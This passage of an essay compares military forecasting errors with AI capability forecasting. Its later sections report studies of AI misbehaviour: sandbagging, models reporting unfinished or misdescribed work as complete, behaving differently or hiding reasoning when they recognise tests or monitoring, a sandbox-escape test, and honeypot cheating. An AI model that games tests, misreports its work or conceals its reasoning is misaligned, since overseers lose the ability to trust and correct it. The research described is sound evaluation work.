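An increase of 180% means *s* is 2.8. Output then rises by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the work. Even if AI wrote code instantly, output could rise by no more than 56%, because planning, reviewing, testing and talking to customers would take as long as before.

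The formula fits the figures, but other explanations could too. Programmers may have used AI for small changes they would otherwise have skipped, or started projects they never finished. A firm can shorten its reviews, but that would not produce the missing downloads, because people have only so much use for new software.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence on how well AI agents do real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated how often its agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

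With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for time horizons, a model that completes 46% of three-hour tasks has a horizon of about two and a half hours. Early in the year, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at which a model should complete 77% of three-hour tasks. By this rough calculation, the horizon at work was about a fifth of the horizon in the test.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because the models and tasks were different and researchers may have kept the easy tasks for themselves or handed over only those they thought an agent could do. On the same curve, the rise from 23% to 46% implies the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months, or doubled every four months, which is about as fast as recent test results have improved. A forecaster who relied on the test score and ignored the gap would have been much too optimistic about March. But treating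 the March figure as a lasting limit would have led to a forecast for October that was much too low.

Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This 54-percentage-point gap is more than twice the seven-month improvement on tasks of two to four hours. A single average for "research" would mislead a manager responsible for either kind of work.

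OpenAI's agents were also exceptionally well supplied. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or more than $500,000 over a 220-day working year. The agents worked beside people who had built the models and knew how to use them. A firm that spends $20 a month on each employee has little reason to expect the same results.

### Three trials of AI tutors

In teaching, three randomised trials reported in 2026 had quite different results. They measured effects in *standard deviations*, which compare a change with the normal spread of students' results.

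| Trial | How students used the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Available with Khan Academy, but students seldom used it | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, 30 instructors at an American university | Students in some sections of a course had access | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

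A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student up to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 moves the same student down to about the 36th. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind compares the gain with more than a year of typical progress.

The simplest lesson comes from *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low's paper on a trial in Tennessee. If a tutor raises regular users' scores by 0.26 but only one student in ten uses it, the average rises by only 0.026. The trial therefore gives little information about how well the tutor teaches, but a school district would need to know the average effect to decide whether to buy it.

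The contrast between Sierra Leone and the other two trials suggests that having a teacher explains the different results, but the trials can't establish this because they also differed in product, subject, country and age group. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's tutor. Even in Sierra Leone, stronger students gained the most, so weaker students gained less than the average.

The fall in grades that Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* has no good parallel in the advance on Kyiv, because getting fuel doesn't make a tank crew worse at driving. Students can get worse at a subject if they let a tutor do the exercises they needed for practice, which may explain the lower grades. If so, a more capable tutor could do more harm unless someone controlled how students used it.

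### Whether organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a general account of such gaps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with clearly checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

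The figures on software releases support them, as does the Tennessee trial, since a better model would not have helped students who never opened it. If they are right, a forecaster should spend less time on next year's test scores and more on how long hospitals, schools and firms took to absorb earlier technologies.

This may not hold everywhere. The firm that He and colleagues studied changed quickly once its managers insisted. Some important uses also need hardly any organisation. For example, one mathematician, Alpöge, guided Claude to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. A criminal who breaks into networks doesn't need a committee's approval either. AI research itself takes place in a few companies that are eager to use their own models, and Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate it.

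A deeper objection is that how much support a model needs depends on how capable it is. A new employee also arrives without the order history or the refund policy, but finds out whom to ask. When a model can't do this, managers may blame the firm's disorganised records, though a more capable model would have coped with them. Models could also take over some of the reviewing and testing that now holds up releases. In Amdahl's formula, *c* would then rise along with *s*. If AI sped up 80% of the work instead of 36%, by the same factor of 2.8, output would roughly double.

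Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about schools, hospitals and large firms over the next few years, but are least convincing about work that one person or one AI company can do alone. New firms could provide better evidence, because they have no old procedures to change. If they release far more software than established firms with the same models, organisation is the main obstacle. If their releases also lag well behind the amount of code they write, the more likely obstacle is the models themselves or a lack of demand for more software.

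## Adaptation after the estimate, in Ukraine and in AI

In June 2023, fourteen months after Russian troops left the Kyiv area, Ukraine attacked a larger and better-prepared Russian army in the south and made little progress. Many of the planners had lowered their estimate of the Russian army in 2022 and not revised it since. AI evaluations also go out of date, because developers replace or improve the model, users change how they work, and people threatened by the model respond to it.

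### How both armies changed

Russia invaded at peacetime strength and lost many of its best soldiers within weeks. It began moving to a war economy in May 2022. When Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv that September, some Russian units there had only 25% to 40% of their soldiers, as Kofman reports in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (2024). Russia then called up about 300,000 men. It had cut its infantry battalions to 345 soldiers before the war, and now restored them to about 500 and raised many new units.

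The new soldiers were more useful in defence than in attack. Russia formed assault companies of convicts, called Storm-Z, and gave them 10 to 15 days of training for work that normally takes months to learn. Defenders had an easier job and more time to prepare for it. According to Kofman, they extended their minefields from 120 metres deep to 500, too deep for the explosive charges that Ukrainian vehicles fired to clear a lane. They stacked antitank mines in threes to destroy mine-clearing equipment. They also flew drones over their own trenches to see what the Ukrainians would see, then corrected the camouflage.

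By late 2023, both sides were using small attack drones that cost less than $1,000 and could disable a tank. Each improvement led to a countermeasure. Russian electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio and satellite signals, became effective against Ukraine's guided shells and rockets. Ukraine later fielded the Hornet, a $6,000 drone that uses onboard AI to find its target and so depends less on signals that Russia can jam. Clark, Crone and Patt report in *The Quick and the Dead* that communication networks, flight profiles and payloads in Ukraine now change over weeks.

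Advances became extremely slow. The 2023 figure below comes from The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*, and the others come from CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*.

| Offensive | Distance | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|
| Opening advances, 2022 | varied | 3,000 to over 7,000 |
| Ukraine towards Melitopol, June to December 2023 | 19 km | about 110 |
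| Russia to Pokrovsk, February 2024 to January 2026 | 50 km | 70 |
| Russia towards Kostiantynivka, August 2025 to June 2026 | 16 km | 50 |
| Ukraine near Oleksandrivka, January to June 2026 | 12 km | 90 |

By 2026, drones had made movement dangerous across a zone 20 to 40 kilometres wide. CSIS estimates that Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month, including wounded and missing, and recruiting about 27,000. For much of the war, Russia had lost two or three soldiers for each one Ukraine lost, but in the first half of 2026 it probably lost nearly eight. In April and May, Russia lost about 400 square kilometres more than it captured. CSIS concludes that Russia has lost the initiative, but the net loss was only 0.3% of the Ukrainian territory it holds.

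### The forecasts for the 2023 counteroffensive

American, British and Ukrainian officers held eight war games to plan the offensive. In the best case, Ukraine would reach the Sea of Azov and cut Russia's land route to Crimea in 60 to 90 days, losing 30% to 40% of the attacking troops and equipment. American intelligence put the chance of success at about even, according to *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive* (Mazurenko, 2023), which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

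The 47th Brigade was supposed to advance nearly nine miles in the first 24 hours and reach the village of Robotyne, but getting there took nearly 12 weeks. On the fourth day, Ukraine's commander gave up massed armoured attacks and sent soldiers forward on foot in groups of about ten. After almost six months, the Ukrainians had advanced about 12 miles.

*Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, explains how the plan went wrong. The original plan was for 12 brigades to attack on a 30-kilometre front so quickly that they would have to beat only six Russian regiments. Ukraine instead spread its forces over several fronts, and its planners hoped that the shock of the attack would make the Russians break, as they had near Kharkiv. When the first attacks failed, Russia had time to use all 105,000 of its troops in the area.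 By then the evidence from Kharkiv was nine months old and predated Russia's mobilisation and minefields.

Underestimating Russia was only part of the problem. Western governments decided four months too late to send equipment, about 70% of the 47th Brigade had never been in combat, and Ukraine had little air support. Even with perfect knowledge of the Russian defences, Ukraine might have failed to break through them.

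Some forecasters did much better. In early February 2023, a secret American assessment, later leaked, predicted only "modest territorial gains", citing Russian fortifications and Ukraine's shortages of training and ammunition (Stars and Stripes, 2023). GZERO Media's *Ukraine’s counteroffensive*, a public forecast published shortly before the attack, predicted that Ukraine would recapture a sizeable area but not cut the land route. Ukraine did not cut the route, but it recaptured less land than the forecast predicted.

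Ukraine's failure did not show that the Russian army had generally recovered, either. In February 2023, the analyst Dara Massicot had said that Russia's adjustments did not resolve its larger problems, including leadership and decision-making (Axios' *Putin's war*, 2023). Russia's slow attacks and heavy losses over the next three years support her view.

### Measuring adaptability before a war

Readiness reports cover an army's soldiers, equipment and training. Nora Bensahel, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Army Times that such indicators "can't tell you anything about adaptability". She and David Barno propose judging an army by whether its doctrine, technology and leadership can change. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Adaptation Under Fire*, a review of their book, describes how they checked this framework against past wars. They already knew how those wars had gone,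 so a fairer test would be to score several armies now and see which adapt.

Other proposals are easier for outsiders to check. Modern War Institute's *If adaptability is our competitive advantage, why don't we invest in it* recommends looking for adaptability in promotions, experiments and budgets. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), by the Australian former general Mick Ryan, stresses the delay between recognising a problem and getting a solution to the troops. Clark and colleagues divide the American delay into weeks for secrecy reviews, months for moving money and years for formal approvals.

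The delay is probably the most useful of these measures because an exercise can test it. The organisers could jam a brigade's drones without warning, then record how many days the brigade takes to find a solution and how many more pass before other brigades have it. A general score for leadership could mislead. Russia would probably have scored low in 2021 because of its rigid command, yet it still adapted, partly by using convict assault units, which are not a sign of good leadership.

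### When a better model replaces the one tested

AI forecasters can measure change more directly by giving successive models the same test. They can do this often, because the average time between model releases at the leading companies is about two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models choose experiments in AI research. Each of the eight tasks sets a research problem, such as choosing training data. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate, fixed AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the model uses the results to design the next one. The model has 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

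Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing time and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

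Improving how the same model was used had a smaller effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient at 53% greater cost. That gain equals about six weeks of progress at the recent rate, though the uncertainty interval includes no gain.

Sometimes a model changes without the tester knowing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, found no contract in which a provider guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Providers who disclosed a change announced it on a website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would miss it.

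### How fast a result ages

If an ability doubles every *d* months, a result that is *t* months old understates the current level by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of three months, a nine-month-old result is three doublings out of date and understates the ability eightfold. But the 95% interval for TasteVal's doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, which makes a great difference:

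| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 3.4 times | 12 times | 39 times |
| 3.0 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 5.0 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 14.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

The last row also comes from TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how much computing time the model had used. They found that quality doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

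Efficiency can grow much faster than the quality of the result because research usually gets harder as it goes on. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.9 works at half the expert's speed, so its multiplier is 0.5. If its successor reaches 1.0 in 40 hours, the multiplier doubles to 1, but the score rises by only 11%. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the user wants the same result sooner or a better result.

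Real research also differs from TasteVal's tasks, which have a quick and reliable score and a problem that someone has already chosen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Because both models lost a similar share, the experiment suggests that progress on messy problems starts from a lower level, but not that it is slower.

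The models' progress may also depend on tuning and combining published methods, and the gains from that may run out. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions. Most were of this kind, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this is only weak evidence that the models are worse than people at invention. But if further gains require new ideas, the three-month doubling may not last.

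Even a lasting trend would speed up only part of a project. If experiments take half of a project's time and become eight times as efficient, the whole project becomes 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. At OpenAI, the success rate of agents on real research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. A three-month doubling time would imply a fivefold gain over the same period, though the two quantities aren't strictly comparable because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

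The models might also do considerably better if a laboratory spent as much on them as on a human expert. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, and Jaffe and Sherburn made only a limited effort at elicitation.

### When users and defenders change

The same model can become more useful as people reorganise their work around it. Some programmers stayed out of METR's repeat trial because they did not want to work without AI.

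Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes their work harder to time, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* discusses. Suppose a programmer starts three tasks together that would each take an hour without AI, and finishes them all after 90 minutes. A researcher who times each task separately would record 90 minutes for each, a 50% slowdown, although the programmer did three hours' work in half the time.

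*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests that findings about people, institutions and workflow may stay informative longer than findings about a model. That is plausible for a hospital's approval rules or a teacher's habits. It held less well for METR's programmers, who changed how they worked within about a year.

An old evaluation can overstate the current threat if defenders have since adapted. Suppose a model can exploit 40 of 100 known software flaws, and companies then repair 30 of those 40. The model is as capable as before, but it can now exploit only 10 of the flaws. Both security fixes and AI-assisted attacks were increasing in the autumn of 2026, so it isn't clear which side was improving faster. The trend in attackers' test scores may therefore differ from the trend in successful attacks. Similarly, Ukraine could not count on a guided shell staying accurate once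 the Russians had learned to jam it.

Work without an opponent, such as filling in a tax form, doesn't get harder in this way. AI improvements also spread faster than an army's, since a developer can give a new model to all its customers on the same day, while a brigade's discovery may take months to reach the next brigade.

### Dating an estimate and setting its expiry

An estimate should include the date of the test, which may be well before publication. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that some models go unmeasured. The forecaster should also record the exact model version and the test conditions.

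*R-BED* (2026), a proposed system for managing evidence about AI, adds a review date, an optional expiry date, and a list of events that require a new check. For instance, someone who changes a model's permissions might have to repeat a security test but not an arithmetic test.

A forecaster can work out a first expiry date from the doubling time. If an error of a factor of *k* is tolerable, the result lasts for

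*d* × log₂ *k*

months. With a three-month doubling time, a result stays within a factor of 2 for three months and within a factor of 1.5 for less than two. With a doubling time of 14.6 months, it stays within a factor of 2 for more than a year. These dates are only a guide, because progress comes in releases. A result may be good for ten weeks and then go out of date in a day.

Findings that a model can't do something should expire sooner than findings that it can. Later models seldom lose an ability altogether, so an old success remains useful as a lower limit on what the current model can do, unless defenders have responded. An old failure may be almost no evidence of what the current model can't do.

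### Revising after one surprise

On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured by then was about five hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* the researcher raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

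That revision combines a higher starting point with faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 12 hours in February would become about 32 hours in December. Doubling every four months would give 68 hours, and reaching 100 would require doubling every 3.3 months. The February measurement alone could not establish such a rate, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The researcher had other evidence, including AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. The large revision may well have been right, but METR's tasks could not confirm it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

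After a surprise, a forecaster should first revise the estimate of the current level, and change the estimated rate of improvement only when several measurements or different kinds of evidence support it. Publishing the forecast under both the old and new rates also helps. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent rate into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on a trend less than a year old.

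The forecaster should also find out whether the cause of the surprise is still present. Kofman, whose 2022 forecast was too favourable to Russia, considers 2023 a better guide to how Russia would fight a long war, because so much of its 2022 performance came from one bad plan. A planner in the spring of 2023 could have asked whether the Russian units in the south were as undermanned as those near Kharkiv had been. After the mobilisation, there was good reason to think they were not.

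## Morale, false readiness and behaviour under observation

In August 2021, the Afghan army and police had about 300,000 members on paper, and the Taliban defeated them in less than two weeks. The records were false, because many of those members did not exist or had already gone home, and morale was so low that many of the others would not fight. Estimates can also go wrong because a government stages a display for foreign observers, as the Soviet Union may have done with its bombers in 1955. False records and staged displays have close counterparts in AI, but morale has a much weaker one.

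### The Afghan forces on paper and in the field

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's security forces over two decades and gave them more than 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. On 8 July 2021, President Joe Biden said the United States had trained and equipped nearly 300,000 serving members. On 1 August, the Afghan president, Ashraf Ghani, announced a plan to turn the war around within six months. The Taliban began their advance on 6 August and took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days, and Ghani fled on 15 August.

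*Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (SIGAR, 2023), an inquiry by the US government's watchdog for reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, cites an estimate by former Afghan finance minister Khalid Payenda that only 40,000 to 50,000 troops had really been available. If he was right, the official figure was six to seven and a half times the real number. This is one man's estimate, but the Pentagon had no better one. An earlier audit had found that the Pentagon did not know the army's true strength.

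The police records show how little the official count responded to events:

| Date in 2021 | Police on the payroll system | Reported present for duty | Number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 111,850 | 96.5% | 107,900 |
| 29 July | 112,431 | 94.2% | 105,900 |
| 14 August | 112,924 | 93.5% | 105,600 |

By 29 July, the Taliban had captured about half the country's districts. On the day before the government fell, records showed that the police force had grown by about 1,000 since June and had lost only 2% of the officers present for duty.

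Some of the names belonged to *ghost soldiers*, who existed only on the payroll so that someone else could collect their pay. SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers in the system. But false payroll entries don't explain why real soldiers gave up. In May 2021, at least 200 soldiers surrendered at six bases in Baghlan province, and another 26 bases and outposts surrendered after private talks with the Taliban.

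### Why the soldiers gave up

SIGAR puts the American withdrawal first among the immediate causes of the Afghan forces' collapse. In its interim report, it had called the decision to leave the single most important factor, according to VOA. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then limited them after it signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft began leaving in May 2021. Afghan units depended on those aircraft for supplies, and some ran short of ammunition, food and water.

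The soldiers had also counted on the Americans to make the Afghan government pay them. Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists, which weakened trust further. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army's 215th Corps, told SIGAR that the agreement had put the average soldier into "survival mode" and made him open to other offers.

Much of what looked like low morale was therefore a sensible judgement about who was going to win. SIGAR relied heavily on interviews with Afghan officers and officials, who had reason to blame Washington. The Pentagon disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions and denied it access to staff. But the timing supports the officers' account. A unit's willingness to fight can also change. Sadat's 215th Corps collapsed in 2015, yet in 2021 it was the only corps still fighting after Ghani fled, and it stopped two days later because it was ordered to.

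A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps explain why such collapses are so sudden. Suppose an army has 100 garrisons, and each surrenders once it has seen a certain number of others surrender. The first doesn't need to see any, the second needs to see one, the third two, and so on up to 99. The first surrender sets off the second, which sets off the third, until all 100 have surrendered. But if the second garrison needed to see two surrenders instead of one, only the first would surrender.

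A survey of average morale could not distinguish these two armies. A forecaster who knows that soldiers are watching one another should therefore assign substantial probability to both a long defence and a rapid collapse, because an outcome halfway between them may be the least likely.

### RAND's method for assessing will to fight

*Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, found that war games and military simulations either left out willingness to fight or included only minor substitutes for it. The study defines will to fight roughly as a unit's disposition and decision to fight, and to keep going when it has to. The definition covers what soldiers do as well as how they feel, so a frightened unit that holds its position has the will to fight.

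RAND's method breaks the question into factors at several levels, from the individual soldier through the unit and the army to the state and society. An analyst judges each factor separately, including leadership, cohesion, training and belief in the cause. McNerney, Connable and colleagues proposed a companion model for national governments, with 15 variables that affect whether a government continues a war. *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, a 2022 article on the two models, describes them as structured tools for analysis. They organise an analyst's judgements and don't measure willingness directly.

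When Connable and colleagues added factors such as morale to simulated battles, the outcomes always changed, sometimes by a lot. That is a good reason to include them, since omitting them amounts to assuming that both sides will fight equally hard. But the result doesn't show that analysts can choose the right values for these factors before a war.

Much of the evidence about Afghanistan was available. SIGAR reported in 2017 that the army lost about a third of its members every year. At that rate, only 30% of a unit's soldiers would remain after three years. Corruption and unpaid wages were also well known. In 2014, General Joseph Dunford, the coalition commander, told the Senate that the Afghan forces would deteriorate once foreign troops left and that only the pace was in doubt. RAND's factors would have supported his warning but would not have shown how fast the forces would deteriorate.

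The most useful precaution would have been to estimate separately how Afghan forces would perform with and without American support. Six months after Kabul fell, American intelligence made the opposite error when it doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. Concluding from Afghanistan that armies backed by the United States don't fight would therefore have been a mistake.

### Refusal, giving up and sandbagging

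Researchers have not shown that AI models feel anything like morale, or that low morale makes their work worse. But a model can fail at a task it is able to do, and some of those failures resemble the effects of low morale.

Refusal is the clearest case. In one AI Security Institute test, a model could try to get out of a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's research, states that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, even with its safeguards off. If a model refused 64% of the time and succeeded in half of its other runs, counting refusals as failures would give a success rate of 18%, which is the better guide to how often it would succeed if someone simply asked. Leaving refusals out would give 50%, which is the better guide to its ability.

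A model may also stop early and report unfinished work as complete. Better elicitation can often correct this, for example with a scaffold that checks the work and prompts the model to continue.

Afghan garrisons differed in their commanders, pay and supplies, so some fought on while others surrendered. Copies of a model share their tendencies, so a request that makes one copy refuse will probably make most copies refuse. But copies that work separately don't see one another give up, so Granovetter's chain reaction can happen among them only if they work as a team.

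Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would make a forecast of ability too low. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covered more than 30 models. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. AISI also tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in December 2025.

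That finding is now a year old and is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limits of its assessment, it listed the possibility that the models were stronger than the company believed. A forecaster should keep sandbagging in mind without treating it as the usual explanation for a low score. A small budget or a poor scaffold can also lower a score, and testers have measured those effects many times.

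### False reports from below

A unit can be unready for combat even if its soldiers are willing to fight. Headquarters learns about readiness mainly from the unit's own reports, and officers may have reasons to make those reports look good.

Wong and Gerras (2015), two professors at the US Army War College, found in *Lying to Ourselves* that untruthfulness was surprisingly common in the American military and that the institution encouraged much of it. The Army passed down far more requirements than units could meet, then asked officers to certify that they had met them all.

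Wong and Gerras used an earlier count which found that company commanders had 256 days a year available for training but had to fit in 297 days of mandatory training. A commander who used every available day perfectly could complete at most 86% of it. If every company reported full compliance, a senior officer could have worked out, without inspecting any of them, that many of the reports were false, however honest the officers who filed them were in other matters.

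Over time, officers stopped noticing that they were lying. *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks review of the study, quotes its description of leaders who had become "ethically numb" and rationalised away their doubts. Officers might think that a requirement was pointless, or that a false entry helped their soldiers by saving time for more useful training.

Wong and Gerras talked to officers but did not audit their units, so they can explain why false reports were common but not how far readiness figures were from the truth. Small exaggerations can add up. Suppose a company is 70% ready, and each of four levels of command raises the figure by five points before passing it on. The top headquarters then receives a figure of 90%. Averaging the reports of 100 companies doesn't remove the error if they all err in the same direction.

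The ratings of Afghan units had similar faults. American and allied advisers often had to assess forces they were training, and they were under pressure to show progress. In October 2010, the coalition renamed the lowest grade from "ineffective" to "established". By August 2011, the highest grade was "independent with advisors", even though the aim was an army that needed none. SIGAR also found that Afghan units had a reason to stay at a low grade, because a unit that improved lost coalition support.

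Whether a report is too high or too low therefore depends on what the person writing it stands to gain. American analysts overrated the Soviets' skeleton divisions because they had no access to them. In Afghanistan, the United States had access to the units and paid for the record system, but still didn't get a reliable count.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

AI developers can run many tests and publish the best results, so they rarely need to invent a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

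Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's users, which could help them train models to do well there.

Choosing the best score from several versions of a model raises the result even when the versions are equally good, because each score contains random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the best of 3 identical versions will appear about 8 points too good on average, the best of 10 about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20 points. On this kind of scale, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up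 several places when ratings are close.

The site's operators disputed the size of the effect and pointed out that votes cast after a model's release gradually correct its rating. That correction works if the released model is the one that got the score, but for Llama 4, Meta had advertised the rating of a different, experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

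Selective reporting also affects safety results. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that confusing wording and incomplete results in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 make it hard to tell how often the model recognises tests. This is a milder fault than publishing only the best of 27 scores, and outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic published as much as it did.

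AI agents now write reports too, as the American company commanders did. Models overstated their results when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with slightly different numbers than it had used in its code. The differences were large enough to change what the solution did, and peralice at first believed the model and suspected that the grader had made a mistake.

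A manager who relies on an agent's summary will overestimate how much work is finished. This error is easier to correct for than a false readiness report, because an agent usually leaves its code and a record of its actions, and someone can check a random sample. For published scores, a forecaster should ask how many versions the developer tested, whether it published all the results, and whether anyone else has tested the version on sale.

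### The Soviet flypast of 1955

In July 1955, foreign attachés at a Moscow air show counted far more of a new heavy bomber, the Myasishchev M-4, which NATO called the Bison, than they had expected. In the usual version of the story, ten Bisons flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight others, so observers counted 28 aircraft when there were only 18.

The evidence for this trick is weaker than the exact numbers suggest. Allen Dulles, who was director of central intelligence at the time of the air show, wrote in 1963 only that people had later surmised the same squadron was flying in circles. This is plausible, because American intelligence later found far fewer Bisons than the show had suggested, but his account doesn't establish how many aircraft flew past twice.

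By 1956, American intelligence analysts were projecting as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, and American politicians warned of a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union actually had fewer than 200. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane, the U-2's first flights over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, photographed nine bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bison heavy bombers at any of them.

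The flypast accounts for only part of the error. Counting 18 aircraft as 28 makes the total 56% too high, whereas a projection of 800 was more than four times the real number. The rest of the error came from analysts' assumptions that Soviet factories would produce bombers at near full capacity and that Soviet leaders, like American leaders, wanted a large bomber fleet. The Soviets soon put more of their effort into missiles. The US Air Force also had an interest in a high estimate because it wanted more bombers of its own.

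A display can mislead a forecaster more about intentions than about equipment. Even if some Bisons flew past twice, the air show proved that the Soviet Union could build a heavy bomber, but not how many it would build.

### How often models recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's tests of models before their release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

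In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

The 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the results were misleading. The model was in a test, so its suspicion was correct. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, or ignored its suspicions, it would behave the same way in both settings. To correct a forecast, we need to know how often the model suspects a test in each setting and how its behaviour changes when it does.

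Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. The company's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices made the model's behaviour look.

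Chinese models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

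### Effects in both directions

The most direct evidence of better behaviour under observation comes from a small experiment by peralice using a *honeypot*, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. With the ordinary instructions, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

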